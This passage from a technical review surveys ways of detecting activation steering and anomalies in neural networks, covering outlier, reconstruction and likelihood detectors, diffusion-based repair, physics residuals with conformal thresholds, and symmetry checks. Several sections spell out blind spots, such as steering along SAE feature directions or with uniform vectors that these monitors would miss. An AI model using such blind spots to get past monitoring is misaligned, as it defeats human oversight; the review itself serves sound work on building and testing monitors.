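LOF(h) = average density around h's neighbours / density around h

where the density around a point is roughly one over its average distance to its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a large value means that h is more isolated than the activations closest to it. With plenty of stored activations around the weekday ring, the centre would score as an outlier, as it should.

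High dimensions also make the push hard to detect with this method. In the worked example, any two ordinary activations are about 90.5 apart, give or take 1, and the push of 6.4 raises this only to 90.7. Real activations are less spread out, which makes the push easier to detect, but the detector still needs stored examples of every kind of text the model might process. A billion activations, each made of 4,096 two-byte numbers, would take up about 8 terabytes.

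Reconstruction detectors compress an activation, rebuild it, and measure what got lost. With PCA the score is

‖(h − μ) − CCᵀ(h − μ)‖

where the columns of C are the retained directions. A push at right angles to those directions raises the error by the full amount, while a push within them leaves it unchanged, however large. The detector of Vogels and his co-authors has the opposite blind spot, so a monitor could sensibly use both. Neither would catch the centre of the weekday ring, which lies in the plane of the ring.

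An SAE can replace PCA. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error summed over a set of activations, divided by their summed squared distance from the mean. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses this score with image models to decide, before steering, whether it is safe to apply. If the SAE reconstructs an image's activations badly, the system uses the unsteered model. An SAE is poorly suited to detecting steering with its own features after it has been applied. If the steering vector v equals a feature's decoder direction d, and the SAE responds to an added αd by raising that feature's activation f by α, it reconstructs the push perfectly and the error doesn't change.

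### Why an abnormal activation can have a high likelihood

A more general approach is to learn the probability density of activations, p(h), and flag those where it is low. For the standard Gaussian,

log p(h) = constant − ½‖h‖²

The density is highest at the origin, where it is e²⁰⁴⁸ times as high as at a norm of 64. But the region around the origin has so little volume that no ordinary activation comes near it, and practically all the probability lies in a thin shell at a norm of about 64. This shell is called the typical set. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites points of high density outside the typical set as an inherent limitation of detection by likelihood.

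This matters for steering in straight lines, because a density detector would pass the midpoint of two independent activations from this Gaussian and score it better than the activations themselves. The midpoint has a norm of about 45, well inside the shell, but its density is about e¹⁰²⁴ times that of either activation.

One correction is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. The typicality score in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) is

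| −log p(h) − entropy |

with the entropy estimated as the average of −log p on ordinary validation data. For the Gaussian this equals ½|‖h‖² − 4,096|. The origin scores 2,048, some 45 times the ordinary standard deviation of −log p, and is easy to catch. The push of 6.4 scores about 20, less than half a standard deviation. So the correction deals with the origin and the midpoint but not with the push, because it still depends only on the norm.

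Likelihood can also fail because unusual data are less varied than ordinary data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) discusses a decomposition that makes this precise. Let P be the ordinary distribution, Q the unusual one and p the learned model. Then

average log p on P − average log p on Q = [KL(Q, p) − KL(P, p)] + [H(Q) − H(P)]

KL measures how badly the model matches a distribution, and H is entropy, roughly how varied the distribution is. The first bracket should be positive, because the model fits P better. But if Q has much lower entropy than P, the second bracket can outweigh the first, and the unusual data get the higher likelihood. This could happen when a strongly steered language model repeats one phrase, because its activations probably cover a narrow range.

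### A generative model of activations

The most ambitious attempt to learn the distribution of activations is that of Luo and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on one billion activations from web text. Training mixes each activation with random noise,

z = (1 − t)h + t × noise

with t anywhere between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the activation. To generate an activation, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The researchers trained separate models for the middle layers of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

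They compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance,

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. For comparison, they measured how far SAE reconstructions were from real activations, even though an SAE starts from a real activation and has the easier job.

| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
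| Another sample of real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The diffusion models did better, by a wide margin on the smaller Llama and a modest one on the larger. However, the formula uses only means and covariances, so a plain Gaussian that matched both would also score close to the minimum. These distances therefore can't show that the diffusion model learned any curved structure. In a more informative, functional test, the researchers mixed ordinary Llama 8B activations half and half with noise, let the diffusion model clean them up, and put them back. Llama's loss in predicting text rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they used SAE reconstructions.

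The same procedure serves to repair steered activations:

1. Add the steering vector, then rescale the result to the range used in training.
2. Mix it half and half with random noise.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps with the diffusion model.
4. Undo the rescaling and let Llama continue.

The noise masks fine detail but leaves the broad content, and the diffusion model fills in detail typical of ordinary activations. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the original.

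Luo and colleagues found that repair improved fluency at the same judged strength of the steered concept, both for SAE features and for vectors that give a model a personality such as "evil". When steered toward positive sentiment at 1.2 times the average activation norm, the model continued "as a young child," by repeating "I was a very good student". With repair, at 1.6 times the norm, it wrote a story about a little girl born with a disability. The outputs at these two settings scored the same on an automatic measure of fluency. Repair helped most when the vector was longer than the average activation. The repaired text was not always good. For the "evil" examples, repair allowed a strength of 3 instead of 2 at equal fluency, but that fluency was only 34 out of 100.

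These results support the view that abnormal activations lead to bad output. Repair preserved more concept strength at a given level of fluency than weaker steering would have, so it did more than weaken the steering. The diffusion model also had no information about which concept the vector represented.

The repair step is applied to every activation in the same way and slightly damages normal ones. Because it doesn't decide whether an activation is abnormal, it produces no false alarms or misses to count. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but leave this to future work. Such a detector would judge each token separately, so it would miss a sequence of activations that are individually normal but abnormal in combination.

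### Weather maps with hot spots

*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) reports error rates for its detector, although the detector checks a model's inputs instead of its activations. The model forecasts surface temperature six hours ahead. It starts from noise and follows a path to the forecast, with the current temperature map guiding each step. Ordinarily such a model produces a smooth path and a plausible forecast for almost any map, including a physically impossible one. This is because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so they process a map just outside the normal range in almost the same way as one inside it.

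Tsakonas and his co-authors changed the training to break this smoothness. For each real map, they searched for a small alteration that disturbed the path most, then penalised the model unless the altered map sent the path off at a clearly wrong speed and in a clearly wrong direction. Their detector measures how far the path strays from a straight line:

score = sum over steps of the average |x(t) − ((1 − t)x(0) + t x(1))|

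where x(0) is the noise and x(1) the finished forecast.

The new detector had an AUROC of 0.991 on maps with artificial hot spots in historically cold regions. The likelihood of an ordinary flow model scored 0.512, close to chance, and the straight-line score applied to that same model reached only 0.599, so the improvement comes from the training, not the score. An ensemble that flags maps on which its three models disagree scored 0.863. With a threshold set to accept 95% of valid maps, the new detector missed 1.6% of the hot spots. The average forecast error barely changed.

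Hot spots may be an easy case, since training used altered maps as examples of what to reject. In another experiment, Tsakonas and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, using the same kind of small alterations, and tested it on pictures of clothing and Japanese characters. The AUROC was 0.955 for clothing but 0.860 for the characters, whose strokes resemble those of digits. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a language model's activations. It would need abnormal activations to train on, and it might detect only steering that produces similar ones.

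### Error rates on language models

Few studies have tested these detectors on steered activations. Much of the closest evidence comes from mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted examples, without assuming a cause. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

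The results for Llama, averaged over layers, were as follows.

| Detector | AUROC, all tasks | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| Count of SAE features never active on trusted examples | 0.737 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance on a learned flow's output | 0.737 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Density under the same flow | 0.581 | 0.475 | 0.872 |

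A detector with an AUROC of 0.74 would catch only about 8% of the anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate, if the scores of normal and anomalous cases followed bell curves of equal width. Results depended heavily on the task. The best detectors were perfect or nearly so on arithmetic, but the average AUROC for Llama on questions about city populations was 0.494. Mistral's anomalies were generally easier to find. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

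Density did worst, and on addition it was slightly worse than guessing. This fits the warnings about likelihood but does not prove them right, because the detectors also used different standards of normality. The researchers trained the flow on the original model, before fine-tuning, and refitted only the Mahalanobis distance to the trusted questions. The other detectors mostly did well or badly on the same datasets and layers. Across these, the Mahalanobis distance's performance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the SAE count. Switching from one distance to another may therefore help less than choosing better reference data.

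*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for failures in unsteered models. Adding Mahalanobis and perplexity detectors to a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, raised the average share of failures caught by 7 percentage points. On some test sets, including one of insecure code, every method caught less than 20% of failures.

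For steered activations themselves, the clearest error rates come from Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, who fine-tuned seven language models to report when someone had injected a vector and what it stood for. Their analysis starts from the one-direction test of the worked example. If ordinary variation is Gaussian, the best detector for a known vector v is

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h' − μ)

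where μ is the activation expected for that prompt. The push then stands out by α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) standard deviations, which comes to 6.4 in the example.

On 121 concepts absent from training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, missed 4.5% of injections, and the worst, Llama 3 8B, missed 57%. No model raised a false alarm on clean inputs in this test. In a further test on Gemma 2 9B, which varied where in the text the injections occurred, the false alarm rate was 4 to 6%. When the test used injections at a quarter of the model's depth, Gemma reported an injection on every input, including clean ones. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 13%.

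The models learned to recognise a family of directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained them on difference-of-means vectors, then tested Gemma on vectors of the same length from other methods. When the cosine similarity to the difference-of-means vector was about 0.7 or more, Gemma detected at least 64% of injections. For PCA vectors, which had a similarity of 0.29, it detected 1%. It detected no injections in random directions, partly because its training data had included random vectors for it to ignore.

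## Conservation laws and equation residuals as checks

The detectors described so far all need examples of normal activations. Checking an output against a physical law doesn't require them, since mass should not appear in a sealed box whatever the activations look like. Whether a violation can still appear in the output depends on how engineers have used the law. In physics-informed machine learning, which combines neural networks with known equations, they may penalise violations during training, build the law into the network as a constraint, or test the output after the run.

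### Penalties and built-in constraints

Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, give the usual training loss as a weighted sum:

loss = λ₁ (misfit to data) + λ₂ (equation residual) + λ₃ (error in the starting state) + λ₄ (error at the boundary)

Each term is an average of squares, and the equation term averages over a finite set of sampled points. A network can therefore have a low loss and still break the law between those points. Yu and colleagues warn that minimising the equation term alone can produce spurious solutions. A penalty also shapes the weights only for the activations that occur in training. The trained network does not compute the penalty, so a steering vector can make the output violate the law, and a later test can detect the violation.

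A built-in constraint works differently. After the network produces an output, a further step replaces it with a nearby output that obeys the law. For the velocity u of an incompressible fluid, which can neither pile up nor thin out anywhere, Singha (2025), in *Learning Under Laws*, uses the projection

Pu = u − ∇Δ⁻¹(∇·u)

Here ∇·u is the divergence, the rate at which fluid flows out of each point, and Δ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Laplacian Δ = ∇·∇. Taking the divergence of Pu gives ∇·u − ΔΔ⁻¹(∇·u) = 0 for any u. Singha used projections of this kind to keep mass and flux balances at machine precision on two standard test problems with shock waves, which took about 10% more computation.

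Now suppose someone steers a layer that comes before the projection. Let g stand for the layers between the steered one and the projection Π, and let C measure how badly an output breaks the law. Since C(Π(u)) = 0 for every u,

C(Π(g(h + αv))) = 0 for every vector v and every strength α

If a model's final step restores the total mass, a mass check passes however strong the steering is. For example, suppose a sealed box has four cells with 10 kilograms of gas in each, and steering raises one of them to 16, bringing the total to 46. The final step restores the total to 40 by subtracting 1.5 kilograms from each cell, which leaves 8.5, 8.5, 8.5 and 14.5. The mass check passes, although the steered cell still has 4.5 of its 6 extra kilograms and the other cells have each lost 1.5.

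The engineer can still detect the violation by running the check before the final step or by recording the size of the correction, which is 6 kilograms in this example. Other signs of steering are also harder to find in the corrected output. When the lawful outputs form a convex set, projection can reduce the distance between a steered output and its unsteered counterpart but never increase it.

All this applies only to a projection that runs at inference, after the steered layer. Singha also describes projecting the network's parameters after each training step, but that does not constrain the output once someone changes the activations. Singha's claim that a constrained model "cannot hallucinate" can hold only for the listed laws, as the lopsided box shows.

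### Writing a law as a number

A sealed box is the simplest case of a mass budget. If fluid can cross the boundary, the budget for a region V is

d/dt ∫ρ dV = −∮ ρu·n dS + ∫ s dV

where ρ is the density, n points outwards from the surface, and s is the rate at which sources add mass. In words, the mass inside changes by what flows in, minus what flows out, plus what the sources add. Suppose a section of pipe holds 50 kilograms of gas, with 3 kilograms a second flowing in and 2 flowing out. After two seconds it should hold 52. If the simulator puts 53.5 there, the residual is 1.5 kilograms. A check that ignored the boundary would report 3.5, and would raise an alarm even if the simulator were right.

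The same budget applies to every cell of the grid. When the budgets are summed, the flows between cells cancel because whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour, so a simulator that balances every cell also balances the whole grid. But a correct total doesn't guarantee that every cell balances. If one cell gains a spurious kilogram and another loses one, the errors cancel in the total and only a cell-by-cell check detects them.

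In an incompressible fluid the density is constant, and the mass budget reduces to zero divergence. In two dimensions, with u and v as the horizontal and vertical velocities, this is

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

This is a state constraint, while the equation for momentum is a trajectory constraint, because it involves the change in velocity over time:

∂**v**/∂t + (**v**·∇)**v** − ν∇²**v** + ∇P = 0

where **v** is the velocity vector, P the pressure and ν the viscosity. Both are examples of the general form D[u] = 0, in which D is whatever combination of derivatives the law prescribes and u is the whole output. The residual is the value of D for the simulator's output. Computing it takes only one run, unlike a symmetry check, but somebody has to know the equation.

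### Why a correct flow has a non-zero residual

A simulator outputs numbers on a grid, so the program has to estimate derivatives from differences between neighbouring cells, and the estimates are slightly wrong even when the flow is right. Take the flow

u = sin(2x) cos(y), v = −2 cos(2x) sin(y)

The field u = sin(2x) cos(y), v = −2 cos(2x) sin(y) has exactly zero divergence, because ∂u/∂x = 2 cos(2x) cos(y) and ∂v/∂y = −2 cos(2x) cos(y) cancel. If the program estimates each derivative from the cells on either side, at a spacing of 0.1, the estimates no longer cancel, and discretization error alone produces a residual of up to about 0.01. Halving the spacing reduces it to about 0.0025.

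This floor depends on the flow as well as the grid. In a flow of the same speed with swirls half the size, the residual at a spacing of 0.1 rises about eightfold, to 0.08, though the flow satisfies the equations just as well. Steering a simulator towards vortices, as Fear and colleagues did, could therefore raise the residual by producing small vortices that are physically valid.

The unsteered model's errors also add to the floor, and taking derivatives magnifies them. With a spacing of 0.05, the usual estimate of the Laplacian subtracts four times the central value and divides by 0.05². An error of 0.001 in a single cell therefore changes the estimate there by 4 × 0.001/0.0025 = 1.6. Halving the spacing raises that change to 6.4, so a finer grid reduces the discretization error but can increase the contribution from the model's errors.

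Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, found this kind of noise in a network that simulates waves. Its predictions looked almost the same as the reference simulation, but their residual was noisy while the reference's was smooth. They suggest running the same residual calculation on one conventional numerical simulation to measure how much the grid alone contributes. The unsteered network's residual gives the whole floor, and only an excess over that could be due to steering.

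A residual can also be suspiciously low. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) studied networks that predict the air flow around a wing section, and computed residuals from an equation for the time-averaged flow of a turbulent fluid. On 200 test cases, the reference solutions had an average residual of 0.192, partly because the grid was too coarse for the thin layer of air next to the wing. A uniform wind blowing straight through the wing had a residual of exactly zero, because all its derivatives are zero and the residual did not include the condition that air stops at a solid surface.

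One of their trained networks produced flows that were too smooth, and in 160 of the 200 cases these flows had a lower residual than the reference. A steering vector that flattened the flow could therefore lower the residual while making the prediction worse. A monitor might work better if it flagged unusually low residuals as well as unusually high ones, much as a typicality score does with likelihoods.

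### Turning a residual into an alarm

Since zero is not the right standard, the alarm needs a threshold that reflects the floor. Conformal prediction provides one without assuming that residuals follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the procedure could be:

1. Run the unsteered simulator from 99 different starting states.
2. Reduce each run to one score, such as the largest residual anywhere in it.
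3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. Flag any new run whose score is higher.

If the new run is the same kind of run as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/100. In general, with n calibration runs and a false-alarm rate of q, the threshold is the score in position

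⌈(n + 1)(1 − q)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer than 19 runs, a 5% rate would require a position beyond the end of the list. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have drawn. For one particular set, the long-run rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

The argument requires the 100 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Scores from independent runs are exchangeable if the starting states are drawn from one distribution, but scores from 99 consecutive frames of a single run are not, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and a simulator that takes its own output as input tends to accumulate errors.

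Gopakumar and colleagues use the size of the residual as the score, so they can calibrate on the network's own predictions, without reference solutions. One method sets a separate threshold for each cell, which shows where a run violates the law, but at a 10% rate it flags about a tenth of the cells in an ordinary run. The other divides each residual by the typical variation at that location and takes the largest value over the whole run, which gives a single pass-or-fail result. Its bounds are looser, and for Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, they were 50 times as wide as the cell-by-cell bounds.

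The method was also applied to a conducting fluid in a magnetic field, which obeys five equations. Using a separate residual for each equation helps identify which quantity has gone wrong, but it raises the total false alarm rate. Five alarms, each with a 5% false alarm rate, could together flag as many as 25% of sound runs. Setting each rate to 1% keeps the total at or below 5%, but requires at least 99 calibration runs.

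Gopakumar and colleagues note that the guarantee covers the residual, not the error in the solution, and that converting one into the other is difficult. They calibrated a well-trained and a badly trained network on the same equation. Both achieved the guaranteed coverage, meaning the share of runs within the threshold, but the badly trained network had much wider bounds. Passing the test therefore means that a run breaks the law no more than is usual for that network.

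Their figures for the incompressible fluid show that coverage is a poor guide to accuracy. On starting states outside the training range, the network's error rose about 35-fold, from 0.000107 to 0.0037, but coverage stayed at 95 to 96%. This is expected if the calibration runs come from the same range as the test runs, because the threshold then rises with the residuals. Similarly, if an engineer calibrated on steered runs, about 95% of steered runs would pass however unphysical they were.

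A guarantee on the solution itself requires reference solutions. Jabbary and Ghanavati calibrated error bands on 100 flows with known answers, and Yu and colleagues also calibrated theirs on data. Neither method would help much with a steered run, which often has no agreed correct answer.

### What steering does to the guarantee

With calibration on unsteered runs, steering breaks exchangeability on purpose. Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, uses a standard bound on the damage, which for false alarms becomes

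false-alarm rate ≤ q + d

where d is the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If steering shifts the distribution a lot, d approaches 1 and the bound becomes useless. Chin also measured a comparable failure in a chain of three networks that simulated electromagnetism, heat and mechanical stress. When later networks received predictions from earlier ones instead of the true fields, coverage in the linked stages fell by 0.58. The layers after a steered one are in a similar position, since they receive inputs unlike those of the calibration runs.

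The calibrated 5% alarm rate serves as a baseline, and the alarm should go off more often on steered runs if they break the law. If steering leaves the residuals unchanged, about 5 in 100 steered runs should set off the alarm. If 30 do, steering has almost certainly changed the residuals, but it may not have broken the law, because small vortices that obey the law could produce the same 30 alarms. A fairer baseline would be unsteered runs that contain vortices of a similar size and strength, but such runs may not exist if the engineer is steering towards something the simulator never produces by itself.

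The guarantee also doesn't limit how many impossible runs the check misses. The 95th-smallest rule fixes the proportion of ordinary runs that score above the threshold, but an impossible run could have any score. How often impossible runs exceed the threshold has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from unsteered models.

### How well residuals track true error

Jabbary and Ghanavati provide the most detailed evidence. They measured the rank correlation between residual and error. This correlation is 1 if sorting predictions by residual also sorts them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

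| Network | Test cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Transolver, a strong attention-based model | Wing sections, familiar conditions | 0.611 |
| Graph network | Wing sections | 0.851 |
| Fourier network, with physics penalty | Wing sections, familiar conditions | 0.397 |
| Fourier network, without physics penalty | Wing sections, familiar conditions | 0.605 |
| Fourier network, with physics penalty | Unfamiliar Reynolds numbers | 0.748 |
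| Fourier network, with physics penalty | Unfamiliar angles of the wing | 0.314 |
| Fourier network | Smooth flow past blunt bodies larger than those in training | 0.770 |

The correlation was positive in every case, which supports residual checks, but it did not rise or fall consistently outside the training range. It was nearly twice as high at unfamiliar Reynolds numbers (a measure of inertia relative to viscosity) as under familiar conditions, and lower at unfamiliar wing angles.

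Their analysis of the floor suggests a reason. For small errors,

residual of prediction ≈ residual of true solution + L(error)

where L describes how a small change in the flow changes the residual. When the last term is large, the residual follows the error fairly well, apart from blind directions in which L is zero. When it is small, the floor drowns it out. The squared error in horizontal velocity was 16.2 at the unfamiliar Reynolds numbers, compared with 4.3 at the unfamiliar angles, so there was more for the residual to pick up. Jabbary and Ghanavati give a similar explanation for the graph network's high correlation, since its errors varied widely and were easy to rank. A residual check is therefore likely to be better at catching strong steering that wrecks the flow than weak steering that bends it.

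Training on the residual made it a worse check. The Fourier network's correlation was 0.605 without the physics penalty and 0.397 with it, and the pattern held in all three training runs. Once a network has learned to keep its residual low, a low residual is weaker evidence that its answer is right. The penalty also changed the errors themselves, increasing those in velocity and roughly halving the one in surface pressure, so the two correlations are not perfectly comparable. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a physics-informed simulator will be easier to monitor.

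A correlation of about 0.6 can still be useful for picking out the worst predictions. Jabbary and Ghanavati averaged five Transolver networks and found that the residual identified the worst tenth of cases with an AUROC of 0.871. Discarding the 10% of cases with the highest residuals reduced average error by about 67% as much as discarding the 10% with the largest errors would have. The audit took about a millisecond per case, compared with nearly four seconds for the prediction. The residual was much worse at locating errors within a single flow, where its cell-by-cell rank correlation with error was only about 0.2.

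They also tested Transolver on a cylinder, a shape absent from its training data. The prediction was visibly wrong, and far from the cylinder its residual, adjusted for wind speed, was about seven times that of wing sections. A ring of high residuals also surrounded the cylinder, but good predictions for wings had the same ring. Without that comparison, it would have been easy to mistake the ring for a sign of the failure.

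Even if the residual can detect error, lowering it does not necessarily reduce the error. In one experiment, a second network corrected the flow in repeated steps. After three steps, the squared velocity error had fallen from 3.92 to 2.29, but the residual had risen from 0.113 to 0.542. An engineer who chose the steering strength with the lowest residual might therefore choose badly.

### Checks for weather models

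Weather models are harder to check because many of the relations forecasters rely on are only approximate. In *PhysXAI*, Mahapatra and Raj (2026) propose a network that takes several residuals of a forecast as input and outputs the probability of a physical violation, its type and a map of where it occurs. They contrast it with the PhysMetrics.Weather suite (Kasteleyn et al., 2026), which they say computes global measures, such as drift in the atmosphere's total mass, and cannot locate violations.

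For mass, Mahapatra and Raj add up the surface pressure over the globe, since pressure at the ground reflects the weight of the air above. Even this total is not strictly constant, because evaporation and rain change the amount of water vapour. Another of their residuals tests hydrostatic balance, in which pressure supports the air against gravity:

r = ∂Φ/∂p + RT/p

Here p is pressure, T is temperature, R is the gas constant for air, and Φ is height multiplied by the strength of gravity. For example, if the air between the 1,000 and 900 hectopascal levels has a temperature of 280 kelvin, the layer must be about 863 metres thick. A forecast with that temperature and a thickness of 950 metres is physically inconsistent.

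Geostrophic balance, between the pressure gradient and the effect of the Earth's rotation, is a looser rule. Its residual is

r = ‖u − (1/f) k × ∇Φ‖

where u is the horizontal wind, f depends on latitude, and k × turns the gradient through 90 degrees. (The formula printed in *PhysXAI* leaves out the turn, so a perfectly balanced wind would get a residual of 1.4 times its own speed.) The rule fails near the equator and in tight storms, where real air does not obey it. Mahapatra and Raj mention imbalance near the eyewall of a cyclone as a useful diagnosis, but a correct forecast of a cyclone would show imbalance there too.

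They count a forecast as a "physical hallucination" if a residual exceeds the 95th percentile of its normal range while the forecast error is below the median, or if a residual exceeds the 99.9th percentile, whatever the error. The first criterion catches forecasts that are close to the truth but still inconsistent, which accuracy scores miss. However, it also means that a forecast with a residual at the 97th percentile counts as a hallucination only if its error is below the median. Steered forecasts may well be both inaccurate and moderately unphysical, and this definition would miss them.

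Mahapatra and Raj report an AUROC of 0.91 for five-day forecasts, compared with 0.75 for the raw residuals alone. These scores deserve little weight. One figure caption calls the system's performance "expected" and gives its ten-day AUROC as above 0.85, while the text gives it as above 0.83. The labels also come partly from the same residuals that the network receives as input, so a high score would mostly show that the network had learned how the labels were defined.

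### When small residuals hide a wrong law

The strongest evidence against relying on small residuals comes from a study that tried to recover a law from data. Jung and Kim (2026), in *Inferring constitutive forces from noisy Allen–Cahn movies with moment equations*, worked with simulated movies of a material separating into two phases. The pattern u evolves according to

∂u/∂t = Δu − G(u)

where G is a force that differs between materials. Their method infers G from noisy frames, assuming that it belongs to a certain family of polynomials. They then tested it on 84 laws, most of them outside that family, and counted an inferred force as a failure if it was wrong by more than 1%. There were 43 failures.

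In practice nobody would know the true force, so Jung and Kim compared four warning scores that use only the observations. They set each score's threshold at the 95th percentile of that score's values on laws from the assumed family, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Warning score | AUROC | Failures missed, out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between a simpler and a more flexible fit | 0.998 | 0 |
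| Residual of the averaged equation used for fitting | 0.939 | 6 |
| Error in forecasting held-out frames at the end of the movie | 0.580 | 38 |
| Smallest singular value, a measure of how well the data determine the force | 0.500 | 41 |

The forecast residual missed 88% of the failures. Another of their experiments suggests that this is because small errors in the force barely change the forecasts. When they altered a correct force by 1% and ran it from new starting patterns, the forecasts changed by less than 0.1%. The noise in the movies was about ten times as large as that change, so a force could be wrong by several per cent and still reproduce the remaining frames about as well as the noise allowed. Similarly, if steering switched a simulator to slightly different but self-consistent physics, the simulator could still pass a short comparison with real data.

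This is a failure of the forecast residual, which compares predicted frames with observed ones. The residual of the averaged equation, which is closer to D[u], caught 37 of the 43 failures and flagged only one of 12 laws from the assumed family. It did well partly because Jung and Kim had corrected the equation for noise and matched it to the way the movies were made.

Disagreement between the two fits, the score that missed nothing, raised too many false alarms on unfamiliar laws. It flagged seven of 12 laws whose coefficients lay outside the usual range but whose forces the method had recovered accurately. This is a false alarm rate of 58%, from a threshold meant to give 5%.

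## Symmetry and time-composition checks

A symmetry check works without the equation that a residual requires. For a network f, a starting state x and a transformation g, it measures the equivariance error as a fraction of the output's size:

equivariance error = ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on x.
2. Transform x, for example by shifting it one cell to the right, and run the network again.
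3. Undo the transformation on the second output.
4. Subtract the first output and divide the size of the difference by the size of the first output.

Suppose a simulator works on a ring of four cells. Its first output is (5, 1, 1, 1), and when the input is shifted by one cell, its output is (1, 4, 1, 1). Shifting the second output back gives (4, 1, 1, 1), so the error is 1/√28, or about 0.19. This check doesn't require knowing the correct output, but a useless simulator can pass it. For example, a simulator that returns its input unchanged has an equivariance error of zero.

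### Fixed patterns and uniform vectors

In a network that works on a grid, the steering vector can differ from cell to cell. Let Δ be the whole pattern, T a shift of the grid, and h the activations at the steered layer. The two runs then compare

- steering after the shift: Th + αΔ
- steering before the shift: T(h + αΔ) = Th + αTΔ
- difference: α(Δ − TΔ)

The activations cancel, so the difference is the same for every input and is proportional to α. It is zero only if TΔ = Δ. This holds for every shift only if the pattern has the same vector in every cell. Wang, Yu and Gao (2023) prove this for a periodic grid in *Restore Translation Using Equivariant Neural Networks*, and *Artificial Neural Networks on Graded Vector Spaces* (2024) has the counterpart for continuous space. On the four-cell ring, the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) gives a difference of length 1.41α after a shift of one cell. The pattern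 (1, 0, 1, 0) gives a difference of length 2α after a shift of one cell but none after a shift of two, so the result can depend on the choice of shift.

This result carries through to the output under two assumptions. The domain must be periodic, so that a shift pushes nothing over an edge, and the layers before and after the steered one must be shift-equivariant. A uniform vector then adds nothing to the equivariance error, while a varying pattern usually adds something, unless the difference has no effect on the later layers' output. Real networks often fail the second assumption, even those built from convolutions, which apply the same operation at every position. Wang and colleagues shifted images of handwritten digits by up to eight of their 32 pixels, with wrap-around, and the accuracy of a small convolutional classifier fell from 98.9% to 35.7%.

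A fixed pattern can trigger an alarm just because it is fixed, even if it has done no damage. Suppose the pattern puts a vortex at one place in the box. The vortex appears there in both runs, so after the engineer undoes the shift, the two vortices are in different places and the error is large, even though each flow on its own may obey the equations of fluid motion. A uniform vector, such as the spatially averaged ones that Fear and colleagues used in Walrus, could reduce the output to nonsense without adding to the error, because the nonsense would shift along with the input.

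An engineer can remove this effect by shifting the pattern together with the input, and any error that remains comes from the network's own layers. This correction requires knowing the pattern, so a monitor without that knowledge cannot make it.

Rotation tests are stricter than shift tests because some activations represent directions. A vector that adds an eastward wind in every cell passes every shift test but fails a rotation test, because a quarter turn makes an eastward wind northward. *Coordinate Independent Convolutional Networks* (2021) derives the general condition that the added vector must lie in the part of the activation that the rotation leaves unchanged. In an ordinary network, that part may not be known. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) points out that the effect of a transformation on hidden layers is often unknown, so in practice the comparison has to be made at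 the output.

The same reasoning applies to errors of any origin. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, studied models that answer questions about charts, and proved that a transformation test misses a systematic error exactly when the error and the transformation commute. Suppose a model reads every value 10% too high. Doubling every bar doubles its answer, so the model passes that test, but adding 5 to every bar raises its answer by 5.5 instead of 5, so it fails. Together, the two tests expose every error that consists of a scaling and an offset. Restyling the chart without changing the data exposes no systematic error, and rewording a question put to a language model has the same weakness.

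Adding a transformation to a symmetry check can only reduce the errors it misses, but some transformations help far more than others. On 150 charts with six labels each, moving all the labels round by one place exposed 44% of label errors, while swapping two labels exposed 5.3%. For the same reason, a monitor for steered simulators would benefit from combining shifts, rotations and reflections.

### How far unsteered networks break symmetries

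Most networks learn symmetries from data, if they learn them at all. In *Low-Rank Clebsch–Gordan Coupling for Equivariant Spherical Forecasting*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several unsteered forecasting networks by rotating the input weather around the globe. They also rotated the fixed maps that a network receives with the weather, because leaving those in place would have changed the physical problem. They averaged the errors over eight rotations and 16 starting states.

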